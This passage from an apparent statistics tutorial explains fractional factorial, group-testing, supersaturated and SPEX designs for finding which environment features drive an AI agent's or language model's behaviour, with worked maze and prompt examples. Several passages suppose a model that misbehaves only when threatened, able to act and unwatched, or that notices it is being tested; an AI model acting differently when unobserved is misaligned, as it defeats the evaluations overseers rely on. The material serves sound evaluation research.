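In one of their four reanalyses, of an experiment on liposomes (tiny capsules that carry a drug), eleven factors filled all the columns of the 12-run design. All eleven intervals for effects on capsule size excluded zero. The estimates ranged in magnitude from 19 to 402, but a single interaction of 58 could produce the 19. In another of their examples, the original researchers followed a 12-run experiment with a full factorial in three factors. Two of the interactions, −31 and −34, were at least as large in magnitude as the second-largest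 main effect, 31. A large effect in a 12-run design is therefore a good lead, but a small one may come from an interaction, even if its interval is narrow.

### Combinations that cannot be built

Some combinations of features are unworkable, although the suites so far assume that the experimenter can build them all. In the maze, a coin at the right-hand wall may be invisible without a lamp. In a text scenario, a message can't sensibly refer to a file that isn't there. Other combinations are possible but so odd that a language model may infer that it is being tested, and its response is then little evidence of how the features affect its behavior.

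It is often easy to choose a fraction that avoids a banned combination of three features. For example, the product ABD is −1 for a coin at the wall without a lamp. In the first maze suite ABD is always +1, so this combination never occurs.

A ban on a combination of two features is harder to handle, because every orthogonal array of strength two includes all four combinations of any two features. Suppose a lamp can hang only on the right-hand wall. Twelve environments can have four at the wall with a lamp, four at the wall without one and four away from it. We estimate the lamp's effect by comparing four environments with four, instead of six with six as in a balanced suite, so the variance is 1.5 times as large. The wall's effect loses the same amount of precision, but the other three features can stay balanced within each group and lose none. We also learn the lamp's effect only at the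 wall, and applying it elsewhere assumes that the two features don't interact.

When there are several bans, a computer can search for a good suite. The usual measure of quality is the determinant of XᵀX, where X has one row per environment and one column for the mean and for each effect of interest. A larger determinant means less joint uncertainty about the effects, and a suite with the largest possible value is *D-optimal*. *Coordinate exchange* looks for such a suite as follows:

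1. Choose the number of environments and the effects to estimate, and write down which combinations are allowed.
2. Pick that many allowed environments at random.
3. Go through the signs in the table one at a time and flip each. Keep the flip if the new environment is allowed and the suite improves, and otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat until a complete pass brings no improvement.
5. Start again from other random suites and keep the best result.

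Bans can block some paths, for instance when two features must change together, so the search may also need to flip signs in pairs.

Tsai and Gilmour (2025), in *Q_B-Optimal Two-Level Designs*, run this search without bans and use a measure that includes a prior belief. If each factor has a probability π of mattering and only main effects are in question, they minimise

Q_B = π·b₁ + 2π²·b₂

Here b₁ measures how unevenly the two levels of each factor occur, and b₂ measures how much pairs of columns overlap. When few factors are likely to matter, π² is tiny, so balance is most important. When many factors are likely to matter, some imbalance is worth accepting to reduce the overlap. The search may miss the best design, especially when that design has a very regular structure, so an experimenter should compare the result with a suite from a catalogue if the bans allow one.

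### Three components out of fifteen

Xie, Lekivetz and Deng (2026), in *TCARD*, study a stricter limit, in which every run has the same number of features switched on. They tested which of 15 prompt instructions, such as "Think through this step by step." or a request to set up equations first, help a language model solve school mathematics problems. Because models follow instructions less reliably when given many at once, each prompt had exactly three. Each design used 21 of the 455 possible prompts. For each prompt, they measured the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, on the same 200 problems.

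Flipping a single sign would change the number of instructions in a prompt, so their search swaps one instruction for another within the same prompt. The swaps are meant to make each instruction, and each pair of instructions, appear equally often. They report perfect balance for several designs, but this is impossible because 21 prompts with three instructions each have 63 places, which can't be divided equally among 15 instructions.

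The main finding was that two instructions expected to help, setting up equations and organising the information in a table, reduced accuracy. To check their results, Xie and colleagues took each of nine designs, combined its three best instructions into one prompt and its three worst into another, and tested both prompts on new problems. With no added instructions, the model got about 83% right. The worst three lowered this by 4.2 to 7.1 points in eight of the nine designs. The best three raised it noticeably in only three designs, by 1.1 to 1.8 points with standard errors of 1.3 to 1.6, and one of those three designs used randomly chosen prompts. The tests therefore give good evidence that the worst instructions reduce accuracy, but not that the best ones improve it.

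Requiring every prompt to contain the same number of instructions makes helpful ones hard to identify. Removing one instruction always means adding another, so the experiment can only compare instructions with each other. The 15 columns add up to a constant, so XᵀX is singular when the model includes a mean. An instruction with a positive estimate is better than the average of the 15, but it may just be harmless if some of the others do serious damage. To find out whether an instruction helps at all, the experimenter needs prompts with different numbers of instructions, including one with none.

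The limit also reduces precision. Each instruction is in only a fifth of the prompts, so even with ideal balance, the variance of a comparison between two instructions is about 1.5 times what it would be if each were in half the prompts. The 21 prompts contain only 63 pairs of instructions, so at least 42 of the 105 possible pairs never appear together, and the experiment provides no direct evidence about how the instructions in those pairs combine.

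### A few long scenarios with many small changes

Environments often come in groups, called *blocks*, that share something the experimenter isn't interested in, such as a maze layout or the week of testing. In the randomized block designs listed by NIST, the US standards institute, the number of runs is found by multiplying together the number of levels of each factor, with the blocks counted as a factor. Testing eight combinations of features in four maze layouts therefore takes 32 runs. As before, a layout that lowers all eight of its responses equally doesn't affect the estimates.

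Sometimes a block is too small for the whole suite. Suppose a company may update its model next week, and the experimenter has time to run only eight of the 16 environments in the half fraction I = ABCDE before then. The experimenter can run the eight environments with BC = +1 this week and the eight with BC = −1 next week. Each feature is then present in half of each week's environments, so the update can't create a false main effect unless it changes how the model responds to the features. The update does affect the estimate of BC, so the experimenter should split the environments by an interaction that seems unimportant.

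A *split-plot* layout is for cases where some features are much harder to change than others. The name comes from farming, where it may be practical to irrigate only whole fields but easy to sow different seeds in parts of each. Text scenarios have the same structure. Suppose two features, P and Q, need a new story that takes a day to write, while three others, R, S and T, need only a changed line. The experimenter can write four stories, one for each combination of P and Q, and make four versions of each by setting

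T = PQRS

This is the half fraction with new letters, I = PQRST, and has resolution V. Within any one story, T equals either RS or −RS, so the experimenter can't separate the two effects using that story alone. The sign is positive in two stories and negative in the other two, so the overlap cancels when the experimenter combines all four.

The analysis has to allow for the fact that versions of a story resemble each other. Let ω² be the variance between stories with the same levels and δ² the variance between versions of one story, including the noise from a limited number of episodes. With W stories and V versions of each,

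variance of a story feature's effect = 4ω²/W + 4δ²/(WV)

variance of a changed line's effect = 4δ²/(WV)

The second formula has no ω² because the experimenter compares versions of the same story. If stories typically differ by 10 points and versions by 5, the standard errors are:

| Stories | Versions of each | Environments | Standard error, story feature | Standard error, changed line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
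| 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.103 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 4 | 32 | 0.073 | 0.018 |
| 16 | 1 | 16 | 0.056 | 0.056 |

With four stories, the estimated effects of the changed lines are about four times as precise as those of the story features. Estimates of interactions between a story feature and a changed line are as precise as those for the changed lines, since they too depend on comparisons within stories. Ordinary regression treats all 16 environments as independent, so it greatly underestimates the error for P and Q. Four stories also provide no estimate of ω², since none is a replicate of another. Writing a second story for each combination of story features provides one, but takes four more days.

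It is often better to vary an important feature by changing a line in each story than by building the feature into the plot. For example, a threat to the model's knowledge could be part of the plot or a single passage in a file. If it is a passage, the experimenter can run every story with and without it, which gives a much more precise estimate of its effect.

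## When there are more features than environments

All the suites described so far have more environments than features, and a regular suite for 31 features needs at least 32. If each environment is a text scenario that takes a day to write, the suite takes over a month. An experimenter can sometimes use far fewer environments, but only by assuming that very few of the features affect the agent.

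### Five environments for 31 features

Suppose that at most one of 31 features controls the agent, and that the agent always goes to the spot when that feature is present and to the exit otherwise. There are 32 possible answers, counting "none of them". Each environment has two possible results, so four environments can produce only 16 patterns of results. The minimum is five environments, which can produce 32.

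To make do with five, number the features from 1 to 31 and write each number in binary. Each digit corresponds to one environment, and a feature is present wherever its digit is 1:

| Environment | Digit | Features present | Agent seeks feature 19 | Agent seeks feature 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sixteens | 16–31 | yes | no |
| 2 | eights | 8–15, 24–31 | no | no |
| 3 | fours | 4–7, 12–15, 20–23, 28–31 | no | no |
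| 4 | twos | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11 and so on | yes | yes |
| 5 | ones | all odd numbers | yes | yes |

For the agent that seeks feature 19, the results are 10011, which is 19 in binary. The other agent goes to the spot if it has either feature 1 or feature 2. Its results are 00011, so the experimenter concludes that it seeks feature 3, which it ignores. More episodes would give the same wrong answer, and nothing in the results would reveal the error, because every possible pattern is the code for some feature or for "none".

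Numbering the features differently wouldn't solve the problem. If either of two features is enough for the agent to go to the spot, the results have a 1 wherever either code has a 1. For 285 of the 465 possible pairs, this result matches the code of a third feature. In the other 180 pairs, one code contains the other, so the experimenter finds only one of the two features. An agent that needs both features 1 and 2 would never go to the spot, since no environment has both, and the experimenter would conclude that none of the features matters.

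Random behaviour is easier to deal with. Suppose the agent goes to the spot in 95% of episodes when the feature is present and 50% when it is absent. With 20 episodes per environment, the experimenter can count 16 or more visits as a yes, and each answer will be wrong less than 1% of the time. A badly built environment is more serious, because one wrong answer can turn 19 into 18 or 3. The experimenter can correct such an error by using longer codes, any two of which differ in at least three digits, so that the true code is still the closest match after one wrong answer. For 31 features, this takes nine environments.

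### Group testing

The same problem came up in medicine when the US army had to screen large numbers of recruits for syphilis. In 1943, Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood from several men and testing the mixture. A negative result clears the whole group, and a positive one shows that at least one man is infected. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) surveys the theory that grew out of this idea. In the maze, each feature corresponds to a recruit, each environment to a mixed sample, and each *active* feature, meaning one that affects the agent, to an infected man.

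If at most two of the 31 features are active, there are 497 possible answers, so the experimenter needs at least nine environments. The simplest method in practice is to choose each environment after seeing the previous result. The experimenter puts all 31 features in one environment and, if the agent goes to the spot, tries half of them. If the agent still goes, that half contains an active feature. Otherwise, the other half does. Five halvings lead to a single feature. The experimenter then leaves that feature out and starts again with the rest. For the agent that seeks feature 1 or 2, this takes 13 environments, including a last one that omits both features to show that no others are active.

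With n features, of which k are active, the number of environments grows as follows when n is large:

| Way of testing | Environments needed |
|---|---|
| Choose each environment after the previous result | k·log₂(n/k), plus a multiple of k |
| Fix the suite in advance and accept a small chance of error | about k·log₂(n/k), if k is below roughly n^0.4 |
| Fix the suite in advance and rule out any error | at least about k²/2 (or n, if smaller); a multiple of k²·log n is enough |

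A fixed suite rules out error only if no two sets of k features merge into the same code. The results are also easy to read if the suite meets a slightly stricter condition, that no feature's code is contained in the merged code of k others. The experimenter can then cross out every feature that was present when the agent chose the exit, and the features that remain are the active ones. With 1,000 features, three of them active, counting the possible answers shows that any method needs at least 28 environments. By a formula in the survey, about 280 are enough to meet the stricter condition.

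The guarantee requires many environments, so for most purposes it is better to accept a small chance of error. Placing features in environments at random can produce a suite with that small chance of error, but interpreting the results used to be hard. In 2018, *Noisy Adaptive Group Testing* reported that only impractically slow methods reached the limit in the middle row of the table. The second edition of the survey by Aldridge and colleagues, from 2026, describes a fast method that reaches it.

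Noise increases the number of tests needed. In the usual model, each result has the same chance of flipping, whether it is a yes or a no. If that chance is 11%, a test provides at most half as much information, so the minimum number of tests doubles. *Exact Thresholds for Noisy Non-Adaptive Group Testing* (2024) derives the exact minimum for two common random designs. It leaves open whether a different design could need fewer tests and whether a fast method can work with that few.

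These figures assume that any active feature is enough to attract the agent, whatever else is present. This assumption can fail when there are many features. Mixing one infected sample with many healthy ones may dilute it too much to detect, and an agent may similarly overlook a coin in a maze with fifteen other features. The method also saves nothing once about 37% of the features are active, because from that point no procedure that rules out error can beat testing each feature by itself.

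### Supersaturated designs

Group testing reduces the result from each environment to a yes or a no. A *supersaturated design* instead uses the measured response, and allows features to attract the agent to different degrees or to repel it. It has too few runs to estimate the mean and all the main effects, so some main effects are aliased with others. The analysis relies on effect sparsity, the assumption that only a few effects are large, and looks for a few large effects that explain the responses.

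The design should keep the correlations between columns small. For two features i and j, s_ij is the sum of the products of their signs across all runs, and it is zero if the columns are uncorrelated. The usual criterion, *E(s²)*, is the average of s_ij² over all pairs of features, and a smaller value is better.

Woods and Lewis (2015), in *Design of Experiments for Screening*, print a design for ten features in six runs. It consists of half the runs of the 12-run Plackett-Burman design. Every s_ij is 2 or −2, a correlation of 1/3 or −1/3, which is the smallest size possible with six runs when each feature is present in half of them. Suppose that features 2, 3 and 6 each raise the share of visits to the spot by 20 points and the other seven do nothing:

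| Run | Features present | Active features among them | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 3 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 2 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1, 3, 5, 6, 7 | 3, 6 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 | 2, 3 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10 | 2, 6 | 0.60 |

The response is 0.60 exactly when feature 1 is present. An agent that responded only to feature 1 would produce the same six numbers, and an analysis that minimizes the number of active features would give that explanation. That conclusion is wrong, even though the design is the best possible by E(s²), there is no noise and the features don't interact, because three active features out of ten are too many for six runs.

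A suite can have a low E(s²) and still fail to identify the active features. Androulakis, Chatterjee and Evangelaras (2025), in *On the E(s^2)-optimality of two-level supersaturated designs*, study designs that start from an orthogonal array and assign additional features to the columns of its interactions. Using all the interactions of the 12-run design makes room for 66 features, with an E(s²) of 11.1. That corresponds to a typical correlation of 0.28, which is lower than in the design with ten features, but there are now 66 candidates and only 12 responses.

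Weese, Smucker and Edwards (2025), in *The Use of Cross-Validation in the Analysis of Designed Experiments*, simulated these designs with 22 factors in 18 runs, 24 in 14 and 26 in 12. They found the largest share of the active factors when only three were active. The share fell as that number rose to four, six and nine, although many of the added effects were larger. Results were worst for 26 factors in 12 runs. The three construction methods gave very similar results.

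The method of analysis mattered more. A common choice is the *lasso*, a regression that penalises large coefficients and so sets many of them to zero. The strength of the penalty determines how many, and analysts often choose it by leaving out some runs and checking how well the rest predict them. When Weese and colleagues left out one run at a time, the lasso found the largest number of active factors but also produced the most false alarms. When they left out a fifth of the runs at a time, it found the fewest active factors. They got a better balance by discarding factors with very small lasso coefficients and fitting an ordinary regression to the rest.

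### Eliminating features in rounds

An experimenter who can wait for results may do better by building the suite in stages. *Sequential bifurcation*, which Woods and Lewis also review, applies the halving idea to measured responses. The experimenter compares the agent's responses with a group of features present and with the group absent, and splits the group if the responses differ. The method assumes that all effects have the same sign. Otherwise, a feature that attracts the agent and one that repels it could cancel out, and the experimenter would discard both.

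Han, Mylona and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Supersaturated Screening Experiments*, propose a method that allows both signs. Each round has four steps:

1. Add a batch of runs, typically about half as many as there are undecided features, with columns chosen for their correlations.
2. Fit a lasso to all the runs so far.
3. Accept the features with the largest coefficients, cutting the ranked list at its widest gap.
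4. Eliminate those with the smallest coefficients, and repeat with the rest.

In one simulated case with 80 factors, five of them active, the first 40 runs were enough to accept two active factors and eliminate 64 others. Another seven runs identified two more active factors, and a final two runs identified the fifth. The method found all five in 49 runs with no false alarms.

That case went unusually well. The table below compares average results with five active factors to those of a single lasso on the same number of runs. The largest coefficient was four times the standard deviation of the noise in the strong case and two times in the weak case.

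| Factors | Effects | False alarms, in rounds | False alarms, single lasso | Missed, in rounds | Missed, single lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | strong | 4.3% | 30.3% | 20.7% | 4.7% |
| 80 | strong | 2.2% | 19.8% | 13.7% | 2.6% |
| 200 | strong | 1.0% | 10.3% | 8.5% | 1.0% |
| 40 | weak | 7.2% | 23.9% | 50.4% | 30.9% |
| 80 | weak | 4.1% | 16.4% | 42.5% | 24.9% |
| 200 | weak | 2.0% | 9.1% | 36.7% | 20.9% |

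False alarms are given as a percentage of the inactive factors and misses as a percentage of the active ones. With strong effects, the method needed an average of about 35 runs for 40 factors, 58 for 80 and 106 for 200. Its shortlist for 200 factors had about six entries, four or five of them right. With weak effects, more than half of the shortlist was wrong.

Han and colleagues want a short list because their next step is a detailed model that needs many more runs for every extra factor. Someone looking for an agent's goal might prefer the single lasso, which selected about 19 of the 80 factors but rarely missed a strong one. A Plackett-Burman suite of 24 environments can test all 19 again. The sequential method also works poorly when many factors are active. With 12 of the 80 active, it still selected only six or seven, so it missed at least five on average.

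Two further problems are likely with agents. First, the method keeps each accepted factor at the level that raises the response. If a coin raises the response, every later environment will contain one, and the response may already be at its ceiling, so it would be better to keep accepted features absent. Second, the standard version scores only main effects, and Han and colleagues report that it fails when interactions dominate the response. Other scoring methods can replace the lasso, however.

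### Decoding interactions with SPEX

Interactions are especially important in text, where "never fails" means something different from "never" and "fails" separately. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) looks for interactions in inputs of up to about 1,000 words or sentences. It treats each word or sentence as a feature to keep or hide, and a *mask* is one pattern of kept and hidden features. The response is a number from the language model, such as its score for a particular answer. A thousand features have over 8 trillion interactions of up to five features, so testing each one is impossible.

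SPEX instead lets the interactions alias on purpose and then works out which one is behind each estimate. The procedure is as follows:

1. **Build a small fraction.** Give each feature a random eight-digit binary code and number the 256 masks in binary as well. A mask keeps a feature if the feature's code and the mask's number have a 1 in common at an odd number of places.
2. **Sort the effects into sets.** The 256 responses provide 256 estimates, each of which is the sum of a set of aliased effects. To find the set for an interaction, add the codes of its features digit by digit, with 1 + 1 = 0. If few effects are large, many sets contain just one large effect.
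3. **Run shifted copies.** In each copy, choose some of the features and reverse them in all 256 masks, so that hidden ones appear and visible ones disappear. An effect changes sign if it involves an odd number of the reversed features.
4. **Decode the signs.** The pattern of sign changes across the copies identifies the features involved.
5. **Remove and repeat.** Do all this with three different sets of random codes. Once an effect has been identified in one of them, subtract it from the sets it belongs to in the others. This may leave another large effect alone in its set, ready to decode.

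With the five-digit codes from the beginning of this section, there are five copies, and each reverses the features whose codes have a 1 at the corresponding digit. The main effect of feature 19 then changes sign in copies 1, 4 and 5, which matches its code, 10011. The interaction between features 1 and 2 changes sign in copies 4 and 5, but so does the main effect of feature 3, so the sign changes can't distinguish them. Kang and colleagues avoid this problem with a longer code, called a BCH code, that engineers developed to correct errors in transmitted data. It gives a different pattern to every set of up to t features, and takes about t·log₂(n) copies.

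The total cost is roughly

3 × 2⁸ × t × log₂(n)

model calls. With t = 5 and 1,000 features, this comes to about 38,000. The calls can all run at the same time, since no mask depends on an earlier result.

In tests on three text collections, SPEX predicted the response to new masks up to 20% better than methods that score each feature separately. In one example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. Kang and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini on a harmless version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. The model got it wrong 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a negative interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the problem.

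SPEX assumes that only a few effects are large and that each involves only a few features. If too many effects are large, hardly any set contains just one of them, so the decoding cannot start. The results also apply only to the text that the experimenter masked.

For agents, the main obstacle is the number of episodes required. Kang and colleagues can read a precise score from a single call, but measuring how often an agent does something takes many episodes. At 20 episodes per mask, 1,000 features would require over 750,000 episodes. A successor, ProxySPEX, needs fewer model calls. Treating whole paragraphs as features also reduces the number of episodes, but going from 1,000 features to 30 only cuts it by about half, because the formula uses the logarithm of the number of features.

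## How interactions make a suite name the wrong goal

SPEX uses tens of thousands of model calls to tell interactions apart, whereas the maze suite, with D = AB and E = AC, has only eight environments. Every main effect shares a column with at least one two-feature interaction, so the experimenter has to assume that those interactions are small. We can see what happens when they aren't by inventing agents whose goals we know, running them through the suite and computing the effects.

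### Five agents in eight environments

Suppose each agent follows its rule without error, going to the spot when the rule is met and to the exit otherwise. Only the fourth agent behaves partly at random.

| The agent goes to the spot if it has | Runs in which it goes | A: coin | B: wall | C: yellow | D: lamp | E: door |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a coin at the right-hand wall | 4, 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
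| both coin and wall, or neither | 1, 4, 5, 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a coin or the wall | 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| a coin, or failing that yellow (60% of the time) | 2, 4, 6, 8; often 5, 7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |
| a coin, the wall or a lamp | all eight | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent in the top row goes to the spot in runs 4 and 8. The coin is present in runs 2, 4, 6 and 8, so its effect is 2/4 − 0/4 = 0.5, and the wall's effect is the same. The lamp's effect is also 0.5, because the lamp is present in runs 1, 4, 5 and 8, which include both visits. The experimenter would therefore report that the agent likes coins, the wall and lamps equally, even though it ignores lamps.

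The fit of the model gives no warning. The equation

response = 0.25 + 0.25·A + 0.25·B + 0.25·D

reproduces all eight responses exactly, and the two spare columns, BC and BE, are zero. Three other agents would produce the same eight responses: one that wants coins only beside a lamp, one that wants the wall only beside a lamp, and one that needs all three. The product ABD is +1 in every run, so whenever two of these features are present, the third is as well.

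The second agent goes to the spot when the coin and the wall match. The lamp is present in exactly those runs, so this agent behaves like a lamp-seeker in all eight environments. The data fit both agents equally well, so experimenters could choose between them only on prior beliefs. Most would sensibly choose the lamp, because matching is a strange goal.

The interaction has the opposite sign for the agent that wants a coin or the wall, and the lamp appears to repel that agent. The fourth agent has a ranked list of goals. It always goes to a coin if there is one, and otherwise goes to a yellow spot in 60% of episodes. Its effects for the coin and yellow are in the right order, but it also appears to avoid open doors as strongly as it likes yellow.

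The last agent is probably the most worrying. It likes three of the five features, but all the estimates are zero because the aliases cancel the real effects. In the full factorial, its lamp effect is 0.25 and its coin-and-wall interaction is −0.25, but the suite measures only their sum. Every environment in the suite has the coin, the wall or the lamp, so the agent always has a reason to go to the spot. An experimenter who sees a 100% response in every environment might conclude that the agent is pursuing something unlisted.

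### Goals that need several features at once

The coin-at-the-wall agent is an example of a *conjunction*, a rule that requires several features together. Its effects follow a simple formula. If a feature is coded A = +1 or −1, then (1 + A)/2 is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent. Multiplying two such terms gives the response of an agent that needs both features:

(1 + A)/2 × (1 + B)/2 = ¼ × (1 + A + B + AB)

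With m features, the product expands into 2^m terms, one for each subset of the features, and every term has the coefficient 2^(−m). González, MacManus and Pereyra (2026), in *Further evidence towards the Fourier Entropy-Influence conjecture*, write out this expansion for any function that is 1 at a single combination of levels and 0 elsewhere. An effect is twice its coefficient, so every main effect and every interaction among the m features equals

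2 × 2^(−m) = 2^(1−m)

If any one of the m features is enough, the effects have the same size but alternating signs. Main effects are positive, two-feature interactions negative, three-feature interactions positive, and so on.

The next table applies the formula to the full factorial. It includes a less strict agent, which goes to the spot in 95% of episodes when all the features it needs are present and in 50% otherwise. The last column shows how many episodes are needed for this agent's main effects to reach 2.6 standard errors, the threshold when testing five effects. This assumes that the variance of an episode is 0.25 and that environments with the same levels don't differ.

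| Features needed | Each effect, strict agent | Each effect, 95% or 50% | Number of nonzero effects | Variation due to main effects | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 1 | 100% | 33 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 3 | 67% | 130 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.113 | 7 | 43% | 530 |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.056 | 15 | 27% | 2,100 |
| 5 | 0.0625 | 0.028 | 31 | 16% | 8,500 |

Each additional feature that the agent needs halves the main effects and quadruples the number of episodes needed to detect them. With 400 episodes, the main effects of an agent that needs three features would probably not be significant, and the experimenter might conclude that none of the features matters. This is a concern for rare misbehaviour. Suppose a language model misbehaves only when someone threatens it, it has the means to respond, and it has evidence that nobody is watching. Even if it always misbehaves when all three conditions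 hold, each condition has a main effect of only 0.25.

An ablation from the training environment works much better here. Removing any one of the needed features lowers the response from 95% to 50%, however many features the agent needs. But if any one feature is enough, removing one doesn't change the response, and the experimenter doesn't know in advance which kind of agent they are testing.

In the eight-environment suite, conjunctions of three or more features cause a different problem, because many of them produce the same results. An agent that needs all five features goes to the spot only in run 8, and the estimate in every column is 0.25. The true effects are 0.0625 each, but each column sums four of them. The effects are therefore easier to detect than in the full factorial, but they do very little to identify the goal. An agent that needs only the coin, the wall and yellow also goes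 to the spot only in run 8, and so do agents with twelve other conjunctions. In all fourteen cases, the experimenter would see five equally attractive features.

### What conflict coding removes

In conflict coding, let x be the list of five codes, with +1 for a feature on the first of the two targets. Let f(x) be the share of episodes in which the agent goes to the first target, out of those that end at either target. Swapping the two targets reverses every code. If the agent treats the targets alike apart from their features, the swap also reverses its choice:

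f(−x) = 1 − f(x)

The experimenter can ensure this by randomly choosing which of the two positions gets the first target in each episode. Then even an agent that prefers the left satisfies the equation on average.

Let g(x) = f(x) − ½, so that g(−x) = −g(x). The coefficient of AB is the average of g(x) times AB over all 32 combinations. If we pair each combination with its reverse, g changes sign between the two but AB doesn't, because both of its codes change sign. The two terms in each pair therefore cancel, and the coefficient is zero. The same is true of any interaction with an even number of features. For a main effect or an interaction of odd order, both parts change sign, so the two terms are equal and don't cancel. *Assumption-lean logistic regression with missing covariates* (2026) proves this for majority votes by the same argument.

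All ten two-feature interactions and all five four-feature interactions therefore disappear. This is what remains in the eight-environment suite:

| Column | Main effect | Remaining interactions |
|---|---|---|
| A | coin | ABCDE |
| B | wall | CDE |
| C | yellow | BDE |
| D | lamp | BCE |
| E | door | BCD |
| BC | none | ABE, ACD |
| BE | none | ABC, ADE |
| overall mean | none | ABD, ACE |

This solves the problem with the coin-at-the-wall agent. When one target has both the coin and the wall, the agent goes there. When the coin and the wall are on different targets, neither target meets its rule, and we can suppose it picks one at random. Its effects for the coin and the wall are 0.5, and its effect for the lamp is now zero. The matching agent no longer resembles a lamp-seeker either. Whenever one target has both features, the other has neither, so both targets satisfy the agent's rule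 or both fail it, and the agent has no preference in any environment.

However, the missing interactions also contained useful information. An agent that wants a coin *or* the wall makes the same choices as one that wants both together. Both agents go to a target that has both features, and choose either target when the features are on different ones. Only present-or-absent coding can distinguish them.

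Interactions of three features can still mislead. Suppose the agent goes to the target that has at least two of the coin, the wall and yellow. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, give the formula for a majority of three, which in terms of shares becomes

f = ½ + ¼A + ¼B + ¼C − ¼ABC

The three main effects are 0.5 and the interaction is −0.5. What the experimenter sees depends on which three features the agent counts:

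| The agent follows a majority of | Correct effects | Where the interaction appears |
|---|---|---|
| coin, wall, yellow | 0.5 each | −0.5 in the spare column BE |
| wall, yellow, door | 0.5 each | −0.5 in the lamp's column |
| coin, wall, lamp | 0.5 each | the overall mean falls from 0.5 to 0.25 |

In the top and bottom rows, the interaction at least leaves a clue, because the spare column should be zero and the mean should be 0.5. In the middle row, the experimenter would wrongly report that the agent avoids lamps.

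Sixteen environments remove this ambiguity too. In the half fraction I = ABCDE, each main effect is aliased only with a four-feature interaction, and each three-feature interaction only with a two-feature one. Conflict coding removes both kinds of alias, so the experimenter can estimate every main effect and every three-feature interaction separately. Building all 32 environments would add nothing, because the other 16 are the same environments with the targets swapped.

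### Interactions that depend on the scale

All these effects are differences between shares, but an experimenter who uses logistic regression will measure them in log odds. Whether two features interact can depend on this choice. Here are two invented language models that sometimes misbehave in a scenario with a threat, an instruction, both or neither:

| | Neither | Threat only | Instruction only | Both |
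|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model misbehaves in | 1% | 9.2% | 9.2% | 50.3% |
| Second model misbehaves in | 2% | 22% | 50% | 70% |

In the first model, the threat multiplies the odds by 10 with or without the instruction, so there is no interaction in log odds. There is a strong interaction in percentage points, because the threat adds about 8 points without the instruction and 41 with it. In the second model, the threat adds 20 points in both cases but multiplies the odds by 13.8 without the instruction and by only 2.3 with it, so the interaction exists only in log odds.

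The same issue comes up wherever researchers study probabilities. *Non-significant p-values?* points out that a logistic model with no interaction terms still implies interactions between the probabilities. *Discourse on measurement* gives an example from psychology in which two influences on memory strength add up, but their effects on the chance of recall interact because that chance is not proportional to strength.

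A threat or an instruction alone raises the first model's rate of misbehaviour from 1% to 9.2%, which would not happen if the model responded only to the combination. The two may be separate influences that add up on some internal scale, with misbehaviour becoming common only when the total is high. An experimenter who looks only at percentage points might instead conclude that the model misbehaves when a threat and an instruction come together. Checking whether each feature has an effect alone helps distinguish these explanations.

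Some interactions persist on every scale that preserves the order of the responses. According to *Additive and multiplicative probabilistic models of infant looking times*, rescaling can remove an interaction only if the lines on its graph don't cross. The feature must also have some effect at both settings of the other feature. If a coin affects the agent only at the wall, no rescaling can make its effect the same elsewhere. *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests*, a genetics study, describes the clearest case of a lasting interaction, in which a factor raises the response in one environment and lowers it in another. The matching agent shows this kind of interaction because a coin attracts it at the wall and repels it elsewhere.

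### How common interactions are

If interactions were very rare, the experimenter could mostly ignore these cases. Besides effect sparsity and effect hierarchy, statisticians rely on *effect heredity*, the principle that an interaction is more likely to be important if the features involved also have important main effects.

Li (2006), in *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, tested all three on 113 sets of responses from published full factorial experiments, mainly in engineering. Li used Lenth's method to decide which effects were active, meaning too large to be noise:

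| | Main effects | Two-factor interactions | Three-factor interactions | Four-factor interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects examined | 410 | 569 | 383 | 141 |
| Active | 170 | 63 | 26 | 4 |
| Share active | 41% | 11% | 6.8% | 2.8% |

The typical main effect was about four times as large as the typical two-factor interaction, which supports hierarchy. But when a system has many interactions, 11% of them is still a large number. A system with five factors has ten two-factor and ten three-factor interactions, and at these rates we would expect about 1.8 of the 20 to be active. With twelve factors, we would expect about 22 active interactions, two thirds of them involving three factors.

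The evidence for heredity was even clearer. Two-factor interactions were active 33% of the time when both factors had active main effects, 4.5% when one did, and 0.48% when neither did. Li also found that most active two-factor interactions were synergistic, meaning that when both factors are set to raise the response, the interaction raises it further. A rule that requires both features has this kind of interaction, whereas a rule that accepts either feature has one that lowers the response when both are present.

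These rates are biased in both directions. Li warns that engineers often run a full factorial only after discarding factors that seem unimportant, which makes active effects look more common than they are. But Lenth's method can miss many real effects, as it did in Xampeny and colleagues' simulation and in Sengupta's experiment with five training changes.

Heredity failed badly in one of the experiments, which varied seven factors and measured the drag in a disengaged wet clutch, a device for passing on an engine's turning force. The grooving of the friction material had a main effect of only 0.067 foot-pounds, compared with 3.01 for rotation speed. Yet grooving was in five of the nine active two-factor interactions. From the reported effects, changing the grooving raised the drag by about 0.98 at one speed and lowered it by about 0.85 at the other. An engineer who screened the factors by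 their main effects would have discarded grooving. Taking logarithms of the drag didn't help, since the number of active two-factor interactions rose from nine to twelve.

### Using heredity to choose between aliases

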